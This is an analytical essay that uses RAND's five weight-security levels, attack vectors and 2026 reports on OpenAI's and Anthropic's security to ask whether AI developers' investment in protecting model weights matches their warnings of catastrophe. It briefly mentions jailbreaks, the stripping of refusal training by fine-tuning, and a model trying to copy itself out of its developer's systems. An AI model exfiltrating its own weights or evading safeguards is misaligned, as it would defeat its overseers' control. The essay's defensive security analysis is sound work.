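# Investment in model weight security as a test of whether AI developers believe their models are dangerous

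## Why would a developer that expects catastrophe guard its model weights?

Model weight security aims to stop outsiders and disloyal staff from copying a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build some of the most capable models, keep the weights of their best ones to themselves and sell access over the internet.

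Leaders of some of these companies also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20%. If a leader means such a warning, the company should be expected to defend its weights against the most capable thieves, including foreign intelligence services. Weak defences might suggest that the leader does not believe the warning. The strength of that inference depends partly on what a thief can do with the weights, and partly on the company's other reasons for guarding them or leaving them exposed.

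### What a thief gains and what a thief escapes

A study of AI theft by RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, focused on weights because they contain the results of nearly everything expensive about a model: processor time, training data and years of algorithmic refinement. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids those costs, and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The price per token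 understates the cost of starting, since a thief needs enough chips to hold a file that may be terabytes in size.

The thief also leaves behind most of the developer's safeguards, the measures that prevent misuse of a model the company hosts. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes several of them. The company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Opus 4 it added classifiers, separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes and block a narrow class of weapons information as it appears. It also pays people to find jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and uses synthetic copies of each one to train a better classifier. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy for models with dangerous abilities, also lists user verification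 and account moderation.

All of these except the trained refusals run outside the model, on systems the developer controls, so a stolen copy comes without them. The refusals are stolen along with the weights, but Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short further round of training.

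Experience with published models supports him. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face from which users have stripped the guardrails, and report that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls the guardrails on published models trivial to remove. Researchers have tried to build models that resist tampering or to erase risky knowledge from them, but critics object that these methods either damage useful abilities or can be worked around. This evidence means that refusal training cannot protect the public after a theft, though it does not prove that a stripped model can help anyone build a weapon.

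Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a lesser problem than theft of its weights, because the developer can shut off access but has no way to recall a copied file. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. Anthropic considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and meant to offer it only to a limited number of companies. It told reporters that it was investigating access through an outside vendor's environment, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). On the published account, these people used the model but did not obtain its weights.

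### Four ways abilities leave a company

Stealing weights is one way for others to get a developer's abilities, and few cases are publicly known. RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second. The certain one involved Meta's Llama in 2023, but as Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris, Meta was giving that model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. We can therefore learn little from the leak about what a determined thief could do to a company trying to prevent theft.

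Stolen research secrets can include training methods, architecture, code and unpublished findings. Engineers can carry such secrets in their heads, and many employees need them to do their jobs. By contrast, few tasks require anyone to read a whole weight file, which is one reason RAND thought weights easier to defend. A thief who steals only secrets must still pay to train a model, but the saving can be large. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that stolen algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Secrets can also be dangerous without a model. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that an adversary who stole or replicated recent, undisclosed discoveries by AI companies could in theory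 decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that American officials did not consider the risk immediate or widespread.

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this practice, called distillation, so the developer has to spot the rival among its customers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called in July 2026 for tighter controls on distillation, which he said was helping China to develop powerful models.

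Finally, a company can release its weights openly, letting anyone download, run and modify the model. RAND notes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. When a developer intends to publish a model, the evidence about its fears is therefore the decision to publish, not lax security around the weights. Özcan and colleagues recount that before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. They object that OpenAI reached this judgement under its own rules and without outside oversight.

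### The danger begins before release

AI companies tend to organise their safety testing around product launches. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, criticises this habit in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It grants that pre-release testing suits goods such as cars and toys, whose main risk falls on the customer. A capable model puts the public at risk while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it. Withdrawing a model from sale ends misuse by customers, and halting internal use ends misuse by staff, but the weights can still be stolen as long as the company keeps them.

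Google's policy makes the same distinction. When a model reaches one of its misuse thresholds, Google requires adequate deployment safeguards only for external release, but its condition on the security of the weights isn't limited to external release.

A company needs its defences in place by the time training produces a dangerous model, and Aschenbrenner thought state-proof security would take many years to build. A leader who expects dangerous models soon should therefore already be spending on security, even if today's models are fairly harmless. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a stolen model can help someone "do something terrible", it can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one. He accepted, though, that the next generation erodes the stolen model's economic and strategic value.

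### The argument in five premises

The case for reading weak security as disbelief goes as follows.

1. The company's leader expects, with substantial probability, that someone will misuse a model like the company's own to cause a catastrophe.
2. Stolen weights would enable that misuse.
3. Capable thieves, including state attackers, will try to steal them.
4. Effective protection is available to the company.
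5. A leader who believed all this would pay for the protection.

If the company has not paid to protect its weights, at least one of the five premises is false. Anyone confident in the other four will conclude that the leader does not really expect the catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner came closest to this in print. The labs believe they are building the most powerful weapon America has ever had, he wrote, "But they do not treat it as such." He thought the belief was real and blamed the weak security on competition between the labs and a tendency among clever people to underrate espionage. Weak security can therefore be taken as evidence that the labs don't believe their models are dangerous or that they believe it and fail to act on it, depending on whether the reader is more confident that the labs act on their beliefs or that they are sincere.

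What stolen weights can do, who will try to steal them and what protection exists are factual questions that engineers and intelligence officials can investigate without knowing what a chief executive believes. What the chief executive expects, and how much someone with that expectation would spend on security, are questions of motive. The two kinds of question are connected because chief executives act on their own view of the facts. One who wrongly thinks that spies have no interest in the company will underspend in good faith.

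Published estimates of the odds of AI catastrophe rarely separate out misuse. Axios observes that "doom" covers both people who turn AI into a weapon and systems that escape human control. A leader who mainly fears loss of control might give theft a low priority. But Google points out that security around the weights also guards against a model that tries to copy itself out, so even that leader has a reason to invest in it.

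Whether stolen weights would enable a catastrophe depends on the model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the theft of GPT-4 would matter little. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* later judged that letting extremists have the models of its day would raise biological risk "somewhat", and that future models would be far more dangerous. By 2026 Anthropic was describing Mythos as a danger in cyberattacks, which makes it easier to argue that stolen weights could enable a catastrophe. That argument assumes that the thief and the person who causes the catastrophe are the same or at least connected. Google recommends a fairly modest level of security for models that could help people of low to medium resources with biological or chemical weapons, partly because it thinks those people are unlikely to be capable of the theft. A state could steal the weights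 and never use them for mass murder, but it might pass them on or lose them. How likely that is depends on how governments behave, which AI companies are poorly placed to judge.

There is little doubt that capable thieves exist. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. The group then targeted more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon, and went undetected for about 14 months. Nevo used the case to show how hard defence is, but he also warned against fatalism, because each improvement reduces the number of attackers who can succeed, even though no system is perfectly safe. It is less clear that better security would prevent theft by the strongest states. Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China, if it made the theft its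 top priority, would probably succeed even against a private company's crash programme. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are partly meant to distinguish protection against the strongest states from protection against less capable attackers.

Protecting model weights takes more than money. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, says in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that protection against a highly capable state would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, which could slow model development. A leader who sincerely expects catastrophe might still reject these measures, for instance because they believe a less careful rival would take the lead.

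Because several premises are uncertain, the argument works better as probabilistic evidence than as a proof. Weak security is evidence of disbelief only if it is more likely at a company whose leader does not believe the warnings than at one whose leader does. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a leader is sincere. If nine in ten insincere leaders would run weak security and only three in ten sincere ones would, finding weak security should lower that confidence to about 57%. If eight in ten sincere leaders would also run weak security, because strong security is too difficult or expensive, confidence should fall only to 78%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the disagreement is about how often a leader who sincerely fears catastrophe would still end up with weak security.

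### Why look at conduct at all

A public warning costs a developer little money and may even benefit it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a post about AI risk weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that some readers took it for calculated fear marketing. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that such warnings have helped the industry as a whole. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of an open letter on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published that May. She then praised the industry's voluntary rules and, by AlgorithmWatch's account, pushed a few months later to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

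David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "demonstrably false" that extinction risk is a corporate stunt, because such concerns predate these companies by decades (the transcript is on openparliament.ca). He is right about the history, but an executive could still find it convenient to voice this old and serious worry without sharing it.

To look past cheap talk, scholars of international relations commonly look for signals that are costly to send. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI and counts political, reputational and monetary costs. The full paper separates four mechanisms. Public commitments tie the sender's hands, sunk costs are priced in from the start, installment costs fall due over time, and reducible costs come up front but may be recovered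 later. A company's pledge to protect its weights ties its hands, an isolated data centre is a sunk cost, and research that is slower month after month is an installment cost. CSET also cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may reckon costs differently from governments. An outsider may therefore infer fear or indifference from a security budget that nobody meant as a signal.

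### The commercial reason to guard weights

Another reason strong security does not by itself show that a leader expects catastrophe is that a company without that fear would also buy a good deal of it. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* (2024) quotes a statement in which OpenAI calls unreleased weights "core intellectual property". Part of the spending on security benefits the company by protecting its own investment, much like a reducible cost in CSET's scheme.

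A company that counts harm to the public will buy some security measures that a purely commercial company would not. Let *c* be the cost of a measure, *d* the amount by which it lowers the probability of theft, *V* the company's own loss from a theft and *H* the expected harm to everyone else. The purely commercial company buys the measure when *d* × *V* is greater than *c*, and the company that counts public harm buys it when *d* × (*V* + *H*) is greater than *c*. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and lowers the probability of theft by one percentage point, and a theft would cost the company $5 billion. The commercial benefit is $50 million, so the purely commercial company declines. A leader who thinks that a theft carries a one in a thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe adds $10 billion to the expected loss, which raises the benefit to $150 million and makes the measure worth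 buying.

Security measures are evidence of what a developer believes when the risk of catastrophe would justify them but commercial losses alone would not. The clearest examples are defences against thieves who would never compete for the company's customers, such as terrorist groups, whose theft of a model might cost the developer few sales. Security too poor to protect even the company's own investment is weaker evidence. A leader who cared only about money would have wanted better, so the neglect may come from haste or incompetence as easily as from disbelief.

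## How much protection would it take to stop a state?

Defences that defeat a hobbyist will barely slow an intelligence service, so a developer has to decide which attackers it means to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study discussed above, sorts attackers into five classes, estimates what each class can do, and describes defences that would probably stop it. Outsiders can use these classes to compare a developer's security with its leader's warnings, if they can work out which attackers those warnings imply.

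### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at companies building the most capable models, eight of them in security roles. Six were government specialists in information security for national security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The company staff could say what their employers might realistically install, but they were also the largest group helping to define adequate protection, which may have pulled the recommendations towards what companies would tolerate. RAND cautions that not every interviewee supported every conclusion.

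The researchers used interviews and published reports to compile 38 ways of getting at model weights, which they call attack vectors. They included most of these because someone had used them successfully against a real system. They included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The list is therefore mostly a record of past attacks on digital systems, few of which belonged to AI companies.

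The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, abusing staff credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and getting around that system through mistakes or forgotten copies. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI software and models, and includes distillation. The other four are intercepting data or entering isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromising suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, coercing or planting staff. A gap in one category can expose the weights even if the others are well defended. Excellent software security does not stop a bribed employee, and a thief can get the whole model from a single forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine.

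### Five attackers and five levels

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the measures from the levels below. The table gives the resources Nevo and colleagues assign to a single operation and a few of the measures they think would stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with a second factor; a log of access to the weights |
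| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and off laptops; tests of the defences by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but start with access) | Interfaces that resist copying; background checks on all employees; two independent layers of defence |
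| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state attackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Weights on physically separate machines; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

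An independent layer is a defence that the security team expects to work even if every other layer has failed. The number of layers doubles at each step above SL3 because the strongest states know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and any of these may defeat a layer without warning.

Under RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding class of attacker, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations by the top class. Even a developer that reached SL5 therefore could not promise that its weights were safe.

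RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3 because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer at SL2 may therefore have good security by ordinary business standards and still have no plan for a disloyal employee, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

SL4 and SL5, the two highest levels, both concern attacks by states, often the same states. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a few top-priority ones. A developer therefore needs SL5 when a government wants its model more than almost anything else it could steal. The phrase "state-proof security" hides this distinction, because a company that resists a state's routine attempts may still fail once the state commits a thousand people and several years to stealing its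 model.

### How likely is each attacker to succeed?

Nevo and colleagues scored each class of attacker's chance of success on each of 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. Deceiving staff into giving up access scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for criminal syndicates. Bribery scores 1 for opportunistic professionals, 4 for syndicates and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for syndicates, 3 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority ones. Military seizure of a site scores only 2 even for the strongest attackers. Syndicates and insiders score 5 on two of the 38 vectors, standard state operations on nine and top-priority operations on 20.

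These percentages assume a target with only SL1 protection, so they do not estimate the chance of stealing weights from a leading developer that has invested in security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class for that attack. But attackers can try more than once. If five independent operations each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

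All the scores rest on expert judgement. The researchers first asked experts for estimates, then showed them draft scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought mistaken. An expert who left a draft score alone may therefore have agreed with it or may have known little about the vector. The researchers describe the results as a "center of mass" of opinion and not a mathematical average, although they did discard opinions that documented cases contradicted. The exercise was approximate, and the researchers' own counts differ. The table contains nine vectors that are likely infeasible for every nonstate class and feasible for a state, while the main text gives eight and the summary "about a dozen".

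The experts agreed most about the weaker attackers and disagreed more about states. They also largely agreed on the defences needed for SL1 and SL2 but argued over details of SL3. On stopping states, their views ranged from the claim that SL3 would already keep everyone out to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. This disagreement matters for the argument that weak security shows developers don't believe their models are dangerous. If SL3 stops everyone, a developer can stop there and still take the threat of catastrophe seriously. If nothing stops the strongest states, a leader who sincerely believes in the danger might sensibly refuse to pay for SL5 and spend the money on limiting the damage after a theft.

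RAND thinks its estimates are more likely to understate the danger than overstate it. Most sophisticated intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it is consistent with how long the SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden.

### What the higher levels do to a researcher's day

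A researcher would notice little at SL1 beyond a password rule and an occasional training session. At SL2 the company issues hardware login keys, tests employees with fake phishing emails, and searches its network for unprotected copies of the weights. Researchers can still copy the weights between company servers if the copy meets the same rules.

At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three options. Staff can use a set of functions that the security team has approved, or run any code they like on a server that releases only a small amount of data. For work that needs complete freedom, they can use a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should have the data-limited access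 and 50 should have access to the isolated machines, with only 20 able to make copies. Many current practices would break these rules because they expose the full weights, including the use of popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings.

The data limit works because weight files are so large. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher has an allowance of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. Compressed copies and even parts of a model can remain useful, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full size, which shortens the time to about eight years. RAND also suggests an overall limit of 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, 50 researchers using their full allowances would exceed that limit many times over. The figures are illustrations,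 and a developer would have to work out limits that are consistent with each other.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an argument for restricting access. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. With 20 employees, the chance that all stay loyal rises to 67%. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be even that confident. His calculation treats each employee's decision as independent. It also applies only to people who can read the weights in full, which is why RAND puts as much effort into the interfaces as into the number of people with access. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

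SL3 also requires spending on staff. RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. At a company of 5,000, that would be at least 250 people.

The step from SL3 to SL4 is a larger change, because the security team stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points. The company moves the weights to physically separate machines and routes all traffic through specialised devices that can do little except carry requests and answers. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions. Where the technology allows, the weights also stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, an approach called confidential computing. Almost all the experts considered this an important improvement, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips.

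A researcher at SL4 would work on a stripped-down computer, comparable to a Chromebook, that runs only approved applications. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much outside code, so the company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own. The company bans phones and laptops near the machines that hold the weights, and no one or two people can access those machines without further approval. Changes to the code that handles the weights are delayed at least 24 hours so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious edit. The company monitors people who have direct access, periodically tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. The security team can also refuse compromises with other departments.

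SL4 also interferes with selling the model. RAND's illustrative limit on outgoing data is 5% of the size of the weights per year, enforced by cables of limited capacity. An installation holding a one-terabyte model could therefore send out 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12 billion tokens of text at four characters each. At RAND's estimate of computing costs, producing that much text would cost only about $60,000, so a busy commercial service would quickly reach the limit. A developer would need many installations or a looser limit. RAND says that choosing the right threshold needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about the approach, with some regarding such limits as extremely useful and cheap and others as ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

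Going from SL4 to SL5 means preparing for an opponent with ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money. Apart from copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Every visitor works under supervision, guards regularly inspect devices, and the company protects the weights as strictly as the US government protects top secret intelligence. Software and hardware come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. Engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated system to diagnose a fault, even in an emergency. The company also provides personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, partly because nobody had built suitable hardware for serving customers under these conditions.

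The experts disagreed most about the measures that do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. A leader who rejects those measures can therefore cite serious security professionals who doubt they are worthwhile. It would be harder to find such support for neglecting SL1 or SL2.

### From a danger to a level

RAND does not tell developers which level they need, but it lists considerations such as what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get comparable abilities elsewhere. A practical way to apply the scale is to ask who would want the model and how much they would spend to get it.

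Extremists would want a model that could guide a small group through building a biological weapon, even if it were otherwise unremarkable. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations among the attackers that SL3 should stop. SL3 also covers employees who sympathise with them and criminal gangs that hope to sell the weights. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from such a model, because its main benefit is to make up for missing expertise. On this reasoning the developer needs SL3, and a leader who mainly fears this kind of attack could stop there without contradiction.

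The reasoning weakens if a state might steal the model for other purposes and then lose it or pass it on. Suppose that at SL3 there is a 30% chance each year that some state steals the weights, and that one in 50 of these thefts leads to terrorists getting them. Terrorists then have a 0.6% chance of getting the model each year. If the model would give them a one in ten chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $6 billion a year, which could justify a great deal of spending on SL4. If their chance is one in a thousand, the expected harm falls to $60 million a year. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice between SL3 and SL4 depends heavily on how much the model really helps an attacker, which biologists can judge better than security staff.

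A model that could automate AI research would be of little use to a terrorist group, but rival companies would want it, and so would any government that hopes to lead in AI and has enough chips to run many copies. Unlike an ordinary stolen model, it could help the thief build its successors. A government might reasonably spend $1 billion to steal it, the upper limit of the budget RAND assumes for a top-priority operation, and the model would be among the few targets that need SL5.

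A developer might reasonably settle for SL4 in this case. A state short of chips could run fewer copies of the model and would gain less from stealing it, and a model that merely helps researchers write code faster might not be among any government's top targets. The right level would rise as the model came closer to doing the research alone.

Developers usually sell general-purpose models, so the same weights may be able to help with both biological weapons and AI research, and they need the higher of the two levels of protection. A leader who warns only of terrorist misuse might argue that SL3 is enough, but one who also expects AI to take over AI research within a few years has a reason to be working towards SL5 already.

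### Research secrets

A state that cannot get the weights might steal the knowledge that went into them. RAND extended its framework to this problem in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, such as a new network architecture, a better way to select training data or a trick for running a finished model more cheaply. It identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker.

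This framework has less evidence behind it than the weight levels do. The evidence comes mainly from a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time, along with follow-up interviews and a literature scan. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale.

Secrets are harder to contain than weights. Engineers carry them in their heads, and they may also sit in code, design documents, chat messages and presentations, while a company can gather its weight files on a few guarded servers. The data limits that protect a terabyte of weights don't protect an idea that someone can explain in a few sentences. Workshop participants said some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, and gave the example of the attention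 mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Outsiders can also sometimes work out an insight from a released product.

People are the weak point against every class of attacker. The workshop participants rated human intelligence and failures of staff discipline as highly feasible routes to a developer's ideas for all five classes, including amateurs. In the 2024 scores for weight theft, by contrast, bribery and the other human routes earned the lowest score for amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rating methods, but the obvious reason for the difference is that an employee can give away an idea by accident, while handing over a weight file takes a deliberate and conspicuous step.

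Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing knowledge so that few people and few machines hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of good business practice. At ISL3 the company formally classifies its information, separates parts of its network and runs a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 call for isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on employees' remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these protections to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does, because researchers make progress by talking to each other. They also think some measures may need government help.

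Companies can set protection for weights and for insights separately. An ISL builds on an appropriate level of weight security, partly because access to the weights can reveal how a company made them. But under the ISL framework, a developer might reasonably combine SL4 for its weights with ISL2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. Whether that is wise depends on the thief, because a stolen training method is of little use, except to sell, to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, while a capable thief can use it to improve every later model. According to the ISL paper, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the tenfold advantage that Aschenbrenner attributed to stolen secrets equals a little over two years of progress.

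In the biological weapons example, some leaked insights would be dangerous even if the weights stayed secure, because cheap methods of improving a finished model could let a small team strengthen one that anyone can download. A model that automates AI research poses a harder problem because it would keep producing new insights, and a state with plenty of chips and skilled engineers might want those as much as the weights. If the developer protected its weights at SL5 but its insights only at ISL2, that state could steal the insights more easily.

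## How well protected are the leading developers now?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. A company at SL3 can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but has little assurance of stopping a state. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not independently verify the report and had no immediate reply from either company.

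Neither Daily Sabah nor Gupta identifies who carried out the reviews, when, or whether they covered every site that holds the weights. These gaps matter because assigning RAND's levels requires judgement. A reviewer has to decide whether a company's software resists copying and whether two layers of defence are independent, so a strict reviewer and a lenient one could put the same company on different levels.

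Two former American officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, has studied the companies' security practices and told the newspaper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She also argued that they need more help from the US government, including classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, gave no rating but said that the companies could do far more and "should frankly be required to". The two officials' comments make the story more credible than the anonymous ratings alone would. But Rosen may have drawn on the same reviews as the unnamed sources, in which case her rating is not independent of theirs.

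Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that two Greek-language outlets summarised. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic accepted that it must invest more to withstand advanced state attackers, and called the protection of the strongest models a matter of national security on which companies and governments must cooperate. Newsit's article and Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* both report OpenAI's answer that the security of its models is a core priority and that it runs several layers of defence, which use AI. OpenAI did not say how many layers it runs, so an outsider cannot tell from the reply whether it has the two independent layers that RAND asks for at SL3 or the four at SL4.

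The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because a company that falls short of SL3 can count only on stopping opportunistic professionals. The attackers who might get past it include well-funded terrorists. Even a leader who fears only extremists would have trouble justifying security below SL3, and Anthropic expects stronger thieves than that. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers.

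### The thieves Anthropic does not claim to stop

Anthropic has published its own account of the limits of its security, which is firmer evidence than an anonymous rating. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks from all its models, states that its ASL-3 security should stop thieves including cybercriminals, corporate spies and hacktivists (hackers with political aims). It excludes from this claim state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders.

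Anthropic counts any insider as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who handles the weights in their normal work and decides to sell them therefore falls outside the standard, even if they know nothing about hacking. Anthropic also sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the exclusion may extend to some of those companies' staff.

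RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop insiders, so a developer could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard in full and still fall short of RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. This conclusion rests on Anthropic's own words and is consistent with the rating the Financial Times reported.

Anthropic is less clear about whether its ASL-3 standard covers attacks by states. In one passage it excludes only state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack methods or by compromising staff, which might imply that ASL-3 should stop a state's less focused attempts. In another it limits the standard to non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It says it makes these exclusions because defence against the strongest attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

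The admission shows that Anthropic's weak security is not due to a failure to notice the threat. The company knows that a determined state might take its weights, and it continues to train stronger models. In the same report it explained why it finds this acceptable: it rated the risk from each of its four priority threats as low or very low, and judged that its continued work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because it can do useful things by staying in business at the leading edge. On that reasoning, today's models do not yet justify the cost of defending them against a state. Amodei's 25% estimate is about how AI turns out overall, so it is consistent with thinking that Anthropic's current models pose little danger. This defence is weak if strong security takes as many years to build as Aschenbrenner thought.

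### Ten controls

Several of the ten notable controls that Anthropic listed in February limit who can reach the weights. A second employee must approve each request for access. Staff log in with hardware keys that work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot capture a usable credential. Only authorised devices can connect to the systems holding the weights, and those devices run only pre-approved software. People with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which shortens the useful life of a stolen session. The systems also block sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

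The remaining controls make copying slower or easier to notice. Limits on outgoing traffic slow the transfer of a file of several terabytes. Cloud policies prevent anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and divisions in the network make it harder for an intruder to get from a minor system to an important one. A central system collects logs and flags unusual patterns.

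How well a traffic limit protects model weights depends on the rate it allows, and Anthropic's list does not give one. At RAND's illustrative rate of one gigabyte a month, extracting a tenth of a one-terabyte model, enough to be useful, would take about eight years. At one gigabyte an hour, it would take about four days.

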